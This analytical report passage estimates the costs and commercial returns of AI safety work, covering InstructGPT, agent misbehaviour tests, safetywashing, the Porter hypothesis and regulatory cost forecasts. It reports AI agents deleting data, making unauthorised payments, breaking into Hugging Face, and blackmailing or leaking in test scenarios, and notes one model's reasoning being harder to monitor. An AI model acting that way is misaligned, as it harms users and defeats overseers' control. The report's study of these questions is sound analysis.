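OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known case of alignment research that made a product better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which often continued a user's text instead of doing what the user asked. They paid people to write good answers and to rank answers the model had produced. They then trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward for further training GPT-3.

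People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, although that figure leaves out wages. The method probably has a negative net cost even if the whole effort cost 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the top of Leike's range, because it made people prefer a much smaller model. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later in 2022.

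Much of InstructGPT's gain came from following instructions better, though, so an analyst who cites it as proof that safety work improves the product would be giving safety too much credit. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic.

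### Would customers pay for a better-behaved agent?

OpenAI tests its agents for behaviour such as deleting data or making unauthorised payments while using a computer. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that the share of misaligned outcomes on one of these internal tests fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives different figures, perhaps from another version of the test. It also gives results with Auto-review, a safeguard that can deny an agent's actions and that OpenAI normally provides to Codex and ChatGPT Work users.

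| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Tom's Hardware | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 points |
| Launch post, without Auto-review | 22.0% | 2.4% | 19.6 points |
| Launch post, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.5 points |

The last row is most relevant to customers who already have Auto-review. Suppose a company gives an agent 100,000 tasks a year at $2 each, 1% of them are as risky as those in the test, and each bad outcome costs it $500. Without Auto-review, the better model saves the company $98,000 a year, nearly half of what it pays for the agent. With Auto-review, the saving is $12,500, so the company would pay at most about 6% more for the improvement.

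OpenAI chose the test's tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so ordinary work should produce fewer bad outcomes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks. In that simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a much smaller improvement than the ninefold one in the launch post's test without Auto-review.

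Customers may gain more from having to check the agent's work less. If an employee paid $60 an hour spends two minutes checking each task, the checks cost the customer $200,000 a year, as much as the agent. Halving them would save $100,000, eight times the damage avoided with Auto-review. OpenAI promotes Astra as a model that customers can delegate to with more confidence, but they would have to trust OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which might persuade a careful buyer to keep checking, and it warns that Astra's extra safety checks can interrupt legitimate work.

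Customers have little reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was already using in its products would have prevented the attack. If so, using them during that evaluation could have spared OpenAI the costs that followed, including any part of the August training pause that the attack caused. An estimate of this gain should use the chance of an attack as it looked beforehand. If an attack would cost $300 million and the safeguards cut its yearly chance from 3% to 1%, they were worth $6 million a year, even though they would have saved $300 million in the year the attack happened.

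### Evidence from buyers

No independent study seems to have measured how much more companies will pay for a safer frontier model. Most of the available evidence comes from vendors. In OpenAI's launch post, people at Cognition, Higgsfield AI, Harvey and Jane Street praise Astra's efficiency and the quality of its work, but none mentions its lower rate of unauthorised actions. Harvey comes closest, saying that the model points out unsupported assumptions in legal work. OpenAI chose which remarks to print and was advertising Astra as its most aligned model, so it would probably have quoted a customer who bought it for that reason if it had one. The lack of such a quote is weak evidence that safety was a secondary reason for these buyers.

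Sales figures don't show whether customers choose a model for its better behavior, either. Zvi thinks Astra's quality helps explain why Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. But Astra was both more capable than Sol and, by OpenAI's account, better behaved, so customers who switched could have done so for either reason.

Some users prefer models with fewer safeguards. Tom's Hardware describes "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer tend to refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told the site that this doesn't make a model more capable, so the people who choose these models seem to want the lack of refusals itself. They may not resemble corporate buyers, who have more to lose from an embarrassing answer.

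Buyers can also switch to cheaper models. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that charged extra for safety would have to persuade customers that the safety was worth more than the money they would save by switching.

The need to keep customers' trust can discourage a safety practice, as when customers object to a developer storing their conversations to look for misuse. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose not to have their data retained, and says it is testing a way to strengthen its safety monitoring while preserving privacy.

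An independent researcher could ask purchasing managers to choose between pairs of models that differ in price, ability and rate of harmful actions. If halving the rate of harmful actions won over as many managers as a 5% discount, it would be worth about 5% of the price to them. The results would be more convincing if the managers were spending real budgets, since favouring safety in a survey costs them nothing.

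Developers may also gain in another way by calling for safety rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry are sincere in their views about safety, but he warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". If a law kept cheaper rivals out of the market, the resulting profit would come from the law and shouldn't count as a return on safety work.

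### When safety scores follow capability

A model's safety score can rise simply because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores are related to capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and found the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, so they used it as a single capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

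| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives answers people like | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |
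| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety tests were no more distinct from capability than many capability tests are from each other. Around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present a gain in capability as progress on safety.

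A developer could announce a better TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model. An analyst who took the announcement at face value might count the training as safety spending and the extra sales as a return on safety. Safety scores for weapons knowledge, by contrast, tend to fall as models become more capable. A developer that wants to keep such knowledge out of its models therefore has to work harder as they improve, and most customers would never notice the result.

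The correlations don't prove that capability caused the higher scores, because rich developers may spend more on both capability and safety. But TruthfulQA scores also had a 70% correlation with capability among base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, so safety training can't be the whole explanation. An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, customers are safer in that respect and the developer didn't have to pay extra for it.

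Later studies found a similar mixture. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same kind, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, yet it correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other bias tests. Tests scored by a language model tended to rank models alike even when they covered different subjects, so correlations between tests can partly reflect how the tests are scored.

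Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, come closer to testing whether a safer agent is a better product. They compared agents' safety scores with their success on 40 retail tasks. Models that did better on knowledge tests also completed more of the tasks (a correlation of 0.60). After controlling for knowledge scores, they found no detectable link between three safety benchmarks and task success. But with only about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations stronger than about 0.62, so safer agents might still be moderately more useful. The more knowledgeable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites other preliminary evidence that more capable agents can misbehave more. It also classifies 24 of 40 agent benchmarks as safety-only,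 so those 24 can't show whether a safer agent is more useful.

### The Porter hypothesis

If safety work can pay for itself, a law that requires it might make developers more profitable. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School made this argument about pollution in 1991, and developed it with Claes van der Linde in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995). They argued that pollution is often a sign of waste, so a strict rule can push firms to find better processes, and the savings sometimes exceed the cost of complying. They recommended that the rule set a target and let firms choose how to meet it.

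Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, objected that firms would already have taken such profitable steps. A company that can spend $1 million to save $3 million has reason to do so without a law. If it acts only after the law passes, it probably had a better use for the money. The three economists accepted that there are exceptions but thought them too rare to make regulation free in general.

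Porter's defenders reply that firms overlook profitable steps for ordinary reasons. Managers have limited time, and their bonuses may depend on this year's results even though the savings would come later. A firm may also avoid paying for research that its rivals could copy, and a rule that requires every firm to do the research removes that disadvantage. Buyers who can't check a company's safety claims might start paying for safety once an official standard makes the claims believable. These are good reasons to think some laws could raise profits, but legislators would still have to identify which ones.

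Empirical studies give stronger evidence that regulation prompts innovation than that the innovation pays for the regulation. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) found that when US industries' compliance spending rose by 1%, their research spending later rose by about 0.15%, though they didn't obtain more patents. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie and colleagues, 2011), which surveyed about 4,200 factories in seven countries, also found that regulation encouraged innovation, but the gains covered only part of the regulation's cost. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of US Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) estimated that stricter air-quality rules lowered the productivity of polluting factories by 4.8%. Exceptions include *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (Berman and Bui, 2001),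 which found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive under unusually strict rules.

Anthropic's misuse filters fit this pattern because they became much cheaper after the company began using them but still cost something. However, no law had specifically required them.

### When the profit motive is enough

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot that may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such advice would damage the agencies' reputations but would not directly harm the provider. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide whether to do more training of their own, and finally compete for customers.

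An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + s/Nᵝ

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, N is the amount of useful safety data, s is how much poor training costs the agency, and β is how quickly more data helps. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the second part. The provider's general data counts for less than an agency's own, because the agency can collect examples that fit its business.

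The provider profits from safety only through higher fees. As a simplified example, suppose extra training would cost the provider $20 million and be worth $10 million to each of five agencies. If the provider can charge fees equal to half of that value, it collects $25 million and does the training. If it can charge only 30%, it would collect $15 million, so it doesn't do the training, even though the training would be worth $50 million to the agencies.

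An agency will pay even less if it can do the work itself. Suppose each agency could get the same protection by spending $6 million on its own training. The provider would save them $30 million in total but receive only half of that, $15 million, which is still less than its $20 million cost. So the agencies spend $30 million on something the provider could have done for $20 million. They would all gain by paying the provider more in advance, but in the model they negotiate separately, after the training is done.

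A provider has a stronger profit motive for safety training when it has many customers, strong bargaining power, or customers who lose a lot from accidents. Flat subscription fees also encourage more safety training than per-token charges do. Competition leads each agency to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit, because a safer agency can take business from the others. But competition also lowers profits, which gives agencies less reason to invest.

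Tsoy finds that a moderate minimum standard for the provider can raise the industry's profits when the provider would otherwise do too little. In the 30% example, a law requiring the training would cost the provider $5 million and bring the agencies $35 million. For the industry as a whole, this resembles Porter's claim, but the provider would still have reason to oppose the law. A very strict standard would reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

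The model leaves out catastrophic risks. Under it, a provider might have reason to teach a chatbot not to give bad legal advice, but has no reason to prevent a disaster whose victims aren't customers of any provider. The model also assumes that more safety data never makes the chatbot less useful, and its main version has a single provider, whereas frontier developers compete.

### A test for outsiders

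An outsider can separate safety work from ordinary product development by asking whether the developer would do the same work if no one, including customers, regulators, employees and its own managers, cared about the hazard. Work it would do anyway belongs in the commercial baseline and costs nothing as a safety practice. For other work, the net cost depends on whether the people who care about the hazard can reward or punish the developer.

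| Practice | Would it continue if no one cared? | Who cares about the hazard? | Likely net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Almost all of it | Hardly matters, since users want the result anyway | None |
| Training an agent not to delete files or make unauthorised payments | Very little of it | Customers, who may pay more or check less | Low or negative |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | No | Mostly the public and governments | Positive, unless the developer expects to pay heavily for an incident |

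Outsiders can compare what a developer offers different customers. Anthropic gives vetted customers a version of its model with looser biology filters, which suggests that the filters don't make the product better for biologists. Outsiders can also check whether developers with no published safety policy do the same work. If they do, the work probably has a commercial purpose, though they may have copied a rival's methods without asking what each part was for.

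For many practices, only part of the spending is a cost of safety. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on people who try to make its agents misbehave. If it would spend $6 million of that anyway to find faults that annoy customers, the safety cost is the other $4 million. Any extra contracts or avoided incidents that result from the $4 million reduce the net cost further. Sales that come from fixing the annoying faults don't reduce it, because the developer would have had those sales without the safety work.

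## Task-by-task estimates and lessons from other regulated industries

A legislator who wants to require a practice usually needs a cost estimate before any developer has had to comply. Governments normally produce one by listing the tasks a rule would create and pricing each of them:

Compliance cost = number of firms × (hours of work × hourly wage + outside fees)

California's privacy rules, for example, require a business to write a risk assessment when its use of personal data seriously threatens consumers' privacy. Economists working for the state talked to people in the industry and estimated that the assessment would take 120 hours in the first year, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The economists priced each hour at $56.40, so the assessment would cost a business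 $6,768.

The $56.40 is the plain average of the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), which amounts to assuming each group does a third of the work. If lawyers did half of it and the others a quarter each, the cost would rise to about $8,100. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire consultants, which would cost them $17,760 at $148 an hour.

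The economists also didn't know how many businesses the rule would cover. They estimated the total cost for a quarter, a half and all of the 52,326 businesses subject to the privacy law ($89 million, $177 million and $354 million) and used the average, $207 million. Rinehart objects to the averaging, and he has a point, since the result doesn't correspond to anyone's best guess of how many businesses have to comply.

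With frontier developers, the number of firms is small and mostly known. The hours are the hard part.

### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart suspected that official forecasts were too low. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with three rules in the first year. These were the California risk assessment rule, a California rule giving consumers rights over automated decisions, and a federal proposal that would have made developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

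| Rule | Official hours | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Quarterly reports on advanced models | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

The 400–580 hours for a risk assessment look like strong evidence against the official figure of 120 only if ChatGPT's answer is left out. The agreement between Claude and Grok is also weak evidence, because language models learn from much of the same text, including complaints about red tape. Their estimates aren't based on observing a company do the work. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and treats the models as a gut check. The models' estimates agreed more closely for later years, when even ChatGPT's 40–150 hours for the risk assessment exceeded the official 18–36.

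The official figures are not much more reliable. The Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total and to cover between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart got 333 hours per company by dividing by 15, but if the same total fell on five companies, each would spend 1,000. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year, or more than $1,700 for each of the 333 hours. She must have assumed far more hours or included other expenses. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The review found one official estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

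In June 2025 Rinehart asked models the same question about New York's RAISE Act, as it then stood. Their answers, repeated in Rinehart's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (2025), ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a frontier developer's first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At $500 an hour, equivalent to the $1 million a year assumed earlier for a safety employee, the first year would cost between $535,000 and $1.4 million, and Anthropic took in the higher amount about every 11 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

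The same article estimates the ten-year cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, at $620,000 to $8.3 million per firm. The low figure is for a company that uses such a system and the high one is for a company that builds it, and their different duties explain part of the 13-fold spread. For builders alone, the models' first-year estimates still differed fivefold, from $27,000 to $132,000.

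Task lists also leave out delays and lost sales. The earlier estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay comes to between $13 million and $800 million a week. If a reporting rule held up a launch by a week while lawyers checked the documents, the lawyers' time would be a minor part of the cost.

### The AI Act and the €31 billion

The European Commission ordered a study of compliance costs to support its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The study estimated the cost of the duties that apply to a high-risk AI system, meaning one used for a sensitive purpose such as hiring. These duties include managing training data, keeping records, informing users and arranging human oversight. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports an estimate of about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. That implies an investment of about €176,000, which is far less than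 a frontier model requires.

Mueller (2021), of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS (2021), a research institute that helped write the Commission's study, replied that Mueller seemed to have used the study's upper bound, which applied the costs to every AI system and included work that companies do anyway. The study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk.

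That assumption reduces the total from €31 billion to about €3.1 billion, if high-risk systems attract a proportional share of investment. The Commission's range of 5–15% gives €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. If companies would have done a third of the work anyway, the €3.1 billion falls to about €2.1 billion.

Mueller defended his figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), saying that it included a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff had left this out because most companies making AI systems already had one, and said that including it would be "misleading". They disagreed about which baseline to use. For a company without such a system, spending €200,000 on one would equal nearly seven years of costs at €30,000 a year.

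The 10% figure was also disputed. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, argued in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* that the law's definition of high-risk was too broad for the share to be that low, and asked for a substitute assessment.

Intellera (2022) questioned another assumption, that compliance costs rise in proportion to a company's size. At a rate of 17%, a company that invests €100,000 in AI pays €17,000 and one that invests €10 million pays €1.7 million. If both had to do the same €30,000 of work, the small company would pay 30% of its investment and the large one 0.3%. The 17% estimate could therefore be right on average but badly wrong for both companies.

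Later figures haven't settled the matter. In 2025 the German AI Association, an industry group whose members would have to pay, put annual operating costs at €300,000, ten times the Commission's figure, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. In a proposal to amend the law, the European Commission warned that late technical standards and delays in naming the bodies that check compliance could raise costs significantly. The 2021 forecast was therefore made before anyone had decided exactly what the tasks were, and nobody can compare it with real spending because the high-risk duties still haven't begun.

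### The price of an outside audit

Outside audits are easier to price because the developer pays a fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for frontier developers and gives a rough price for each.

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, with limited access to internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
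| 2 | Spends months on one or more systems, reproduces some of the company's tests and interviews staff | $1 million or more |
| 3 and 4 | Monitors the whole company continuously, at level 4 well enough to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to these fees and don't explain how they arrived at them. A quick calculation suggests that the first fee is at least reasonable. Five auditors working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks put in 2,400 hours, which cost $480,000 at $200 an hour. The fees for the higher levels are harder to check because there are no actual bills to compare them with. Brundage and colleagues consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible.

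Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test frontier models or hope to audit them. They know more than most people about what such work costs, but they also want audits to look affordable.

An audit costs the developer more than the auditor's fee. At level 2, an auditor needs training logs, compute records and interviews with people from several departments. If the developer's staff spent 3,000 hours providing these at $500 an hour, their time would cost $1.5 million, more than a $1 million fee. The developer may also have to supply compute and build a secure room where auditors can see sensitive material. Any contracts the audit helps the developer win would reduce the net cost.

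Even several million dollars a year is small for a company of Anthropic's size. But a law that made every developer buy audits in the same year could push fees well above these estimates, because few organisations can do them.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, the best-known test of official forecasts, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) examined 28 environmental and workplace-safety rules for which they could find both a regulator's forecast and a later study of the actual cost. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

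That doesn't necessarily justify marking down every forecast, because total cost depends on both the amount of work and the price of each unit. Suppose an agency expects a rule to make ten developers each monitor 100 million agent tasks at one cent a task, for $10 million in total. If the rule turns out to cover only six of them, it costs $6 million, even though the agency was right about the price. The public also gets 40% less monitoring than the agency expected.

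An earlier version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), shows how often each part was wrong. It covers 25 rules and counts a forecast as about right if the actual figure fell within 25% of the forecast or within the agency's own range.

| Forecast of | About right | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution or exposure reduced | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
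| Cost per unit | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The two main US agencies in the study, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), underestimated unit costs about as often as they overestimated them. The study's overestimates were concentrated in state and foreign rules and in rules that used markets, such as those for tradable pollution permits. Agencies overestimated costs for seven of the eight market-based rules. Early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide went as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits later sold for about $150.

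New technology explains many of the overestimates. In 1986 no one could manufacture the coolant HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners instead of the ozone-destroying chemical that regulators were phasing out. A Firestone executive warned that OSHA's exposure limit for vinyl chloride, which causes cancer in plastics workers, would bring "economic disaster", but a later study put the cost at about $20 million a year, according to The American Prospect. Harrington and colleagues note that a cheaper process reached the market within a year of the rule.

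Some of the savings came from companies doing less than regulators had expected. Coke-oven operators spent far less than OSHA had forecast, mainly because many didn't fully comply. Lead smelters gave workers protective gear instead of installing the expensive equipment regulators had in mind, and the air in the plants stayed badly polluted. Regulators also tend to soften a rule late in the process without lowering the cost estimate. Overestimates persist because hardly anyone corrects them, whereas industry has good reason to point out underestimates.

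These comparisons cover only direct spending and leave out management time, interrupted production and discouraged investment, which nobody had forecast or measured. They also include only rules that someone later studied, and economists may have been most interested in studying the market-based ones.

In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and drew no general conclusion about whether cost forecasts tend to be too high or too low. They found evidence about the direction of the error in total cost for only three rules. Two of those forecasts were probably too high and one was fairly accurate. Unit cost forecasts were probably too high for at least some firms under four rules and too low under two.

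The more useful finding is that the EPA often priced the wrong tasks, since firms complied with 10 of the 13 rules in a different way from the one it had expected. When it limited toxic fumes from car paint, the EPA expected most plants to install expensive equipment to clean the exhaust. Carmakers mostly had their suppliers change the paint instead, and did so for all their factories at once. With renewable fuel, the EPA made the opposite mistake by counting on large supplies of cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste, which the industry never managed to produce.

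Anyone who had used the cost of Anthropic's misuse filters in January 2025 to predict their future cost would have estimated too high, as happened with car paint, because the company had a far cheaper design a year later.

### Audits under Sarbanes–Oxley

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 is the closest parallel to AI audits. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check the assessment. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forecast that this would cost about $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's fee. Two years later Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 mostly large companies and found that they had spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year. The SEC's average included many smaller companies,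 and the managers had an incentive to report high costs, but the gap is too wide for those factors to explain all of it. The auditor's fee, missing from the forecast, was one of the largest expenses.

A survey can't show what the companies would have spent without the rule. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) estimates this by comparing companies just above and just below a size cut-off. Companies whose public float was at least $75 million had to comply from late 2004, while smaller ones got an extension. A company with a float of $76 million is much like one with $74 million, so a jump in audit fees at the cut-off is probably due to the rule. If the smaller company paid $700,000 and the larger one $1.4 million, the estimated cost of the rule would be $700,000.

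The bunching studies showed that some companies kept their float down to avoid the rule, which would bias a comparison of companies above and below the cut-off. Iliev therefore classified companies by their float in 2002, before they knew the cut-off would matter for these audits. He found that the rule roughly doubled audit fees. Companies also reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but on balance the rule reduced the market value of small companies.

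This is a better design than any study of AI rules has yet managed, though it measures the cost only for companies near $75 million, and only when auditors and clients were doing the work for the first time. Large companies pay more in dollars and much less relative to their size. The GAO reported in 2006 that the median company worth $75 million or less paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the median company worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. (These are total audit fees, of which the new requirement was only a part.)

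### Traffic and apps after Europe's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Most of its cost to websites came from lost visitors and data, which would not appear in a task list. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) used records from 1,084 companies that tracked their web traffic with Adobe's software. Compared with the trend a year earlier, page views by EU users and online sales both fell by about 12% after the law took effect.

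But the law also restricted how sites could record visits. Suppose a site had 1,000 recorded visits before the law and 880 afterwards. If 8% of the remaining visitors refused tracking, the real number of visits was about 957, and the site had lost 4% of its traffic instead of 12%. Goldberg and colleagues concluded that sites had both lost traffic and recorded less of what remained, and calculated bounds for each effect. An AI developer that let customers opt out of data retention would have the same problem counting its users from its logs.

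*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

The keep-or-drop inequality implies that a developer who withdrew an app expected compliance to cost more than the app was worth. If a hobbyist's app earned $200 a year, its withdrawal shows only that the expected cost was more than $200. A rule that costs very little per app can therefore remove a third of apps. The fall in new apps is more worrying because some of the apps that were never released might have become popular, and that loss wouldn't appear in a compliance budget. Google was also removing low-quality apps during these years, so not every departure was due to the law.

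Large firms seem to have coped better. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the law took effect, and mostly kept the biggest ones, such as Google. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

### Safety rules and the cost of reactors

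Nuclear power is the usual warning about what safety rules can do to an industry. American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, while regulators were adding requirements. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. They also found that the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained only part of that increase, as builders had also become much less productive. At recent plants, productivity was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

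A simplified example shows why the causes are hard to separate. Suppose a rule requires 20% more concrete in a wall that used to cost $100 million, and workers now take twice as long to pour each cubic yard, doubling its cost, so the wall costs $240 million. The rule alone would have added $20 million and the slower work alone $100 million. The remaining $20 million is a joint cost that comes from pouring the extra concrete slowly. A Shapley calculation would split it equally between the two causes, making the rule responsible for $30 million of the $140 million increase. But if the workers were slow because they kept stopping for safety inspections, the rule would be responsible for much more.

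*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much more slowly in most of the other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. So safety regulation doesn't inevitably make reactors as expensive as American ones, but the comparison is limited because the countries differed in both their rules and how they built.

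### When a figure can be borrowed

An estimate from another industry is a fair guide to AI only if four things are similar: how much of the cost is fixed, how fast the technology changes, how many firms have to comply, and how strictly the government enforces the rule. None of these industries matches frontier AI on all four.

| Evidence | Fixed costs | Technical change | Number of firms | Enforcement |
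|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution and workplace rules | Equipment at each plant | Mostly slow | Often hundreds of plants | Inspections, sometimes weak |
| Sarbanes–Oxley audits | High for each company | Slow | Thousands | Strict, since an auditor must sign |
| Data protection | Legal work for each company | Fairly fast | Millions of sites and apps | Uneven, with very large fines possible |
| Nuclear construction | Very high for each reactor | Slow | A few dozen | Strict, with a licence for every plant |
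| Frontier AI | High for each developer, low for each extra user | Very fast | About a dozen | Mostly untested |

Sarbanes–Oxley is the closest comparison for fixed costs, because an auditor has to learn how a company works whatever its size. But the law applied to thousands of companies, so accounting firms could spread the cost of training and standard methods across many clients. A dozen AI developers can't support a large audit industry, so audit fees may stay high for longer.

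Nuclear power, like frontier AI, has few builders, but they have to build a reactor's safety features again at every site, while an AI developer can copy a filter to every data centre. Data-protection law is the best match for speed, though most of the firms it affected were tiny.

Weak enforcement could make any cost estimate borrowed from another industry too high. California's SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, so the cost depends heavily on how much a developer decides to promise, whereas a factory can't choose its own pollution limit.

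The direction of forecast errors in other industries is only a partial guide to AI. Forecasters who price a technical safeguard with today's methods will probably overestimate its unit cost, especially if the law lets developers choose how to comply. This should apply more to AI than to power stations, because AI technology changes much faster. Forecasters may well underestimate the cost of audits, as they did under Sarbanes–Oxley, if they leave out staff time or a shortage of auditors. Total cost is harder to predict than in the environmental cases. Regulators there tended to overestimate how much pollution a rule would remove, whereas AI use is growing so fast that forecasters could easily underestimate how much there will be to check. If the cost of checking each request fell to a thirtieth while the number of requests grew sixtyfold, the total would double.

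The finding that compliance burdens small firms more heavily is safer to apply to AI developers, because it follows from fixed costs and appeared under both Sarbanes–Oxley and data-protection law. The unprepared developer in the earlier SB 53 example would spend $3.2 million a year to comply. That is 0.64% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and about 0.005% for Anthropic at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026.

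For the same reason, the percentages don't transfer to frontier developers. The Commission's 17% came from an AI product that cost about €176,000. Applying it to a $1 billion training run would give $170 million for keeping records, informing users and similar work. The 12% fall in web sales comes from sites that relied on tracking their visitors, and the doubling of audit fees from small listed companies in a single year. An analyst who wants a figure for a frontier developer would do better to borrow the list of tasks, price each one at the developer's own wages and compute costs, and add the delays and lost sales that the list leaves out.

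## One practice estimated by every method: monitoring AI agents

A developer can use AI systems to monitor the AI agents that write code and run experiments on its computers, and to alert staff when something looks wrong. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and published an estimate of the compute that monitoring uses. Developers publish cost figures for few safety practices, so monitoring is a good case for testing the other methods.

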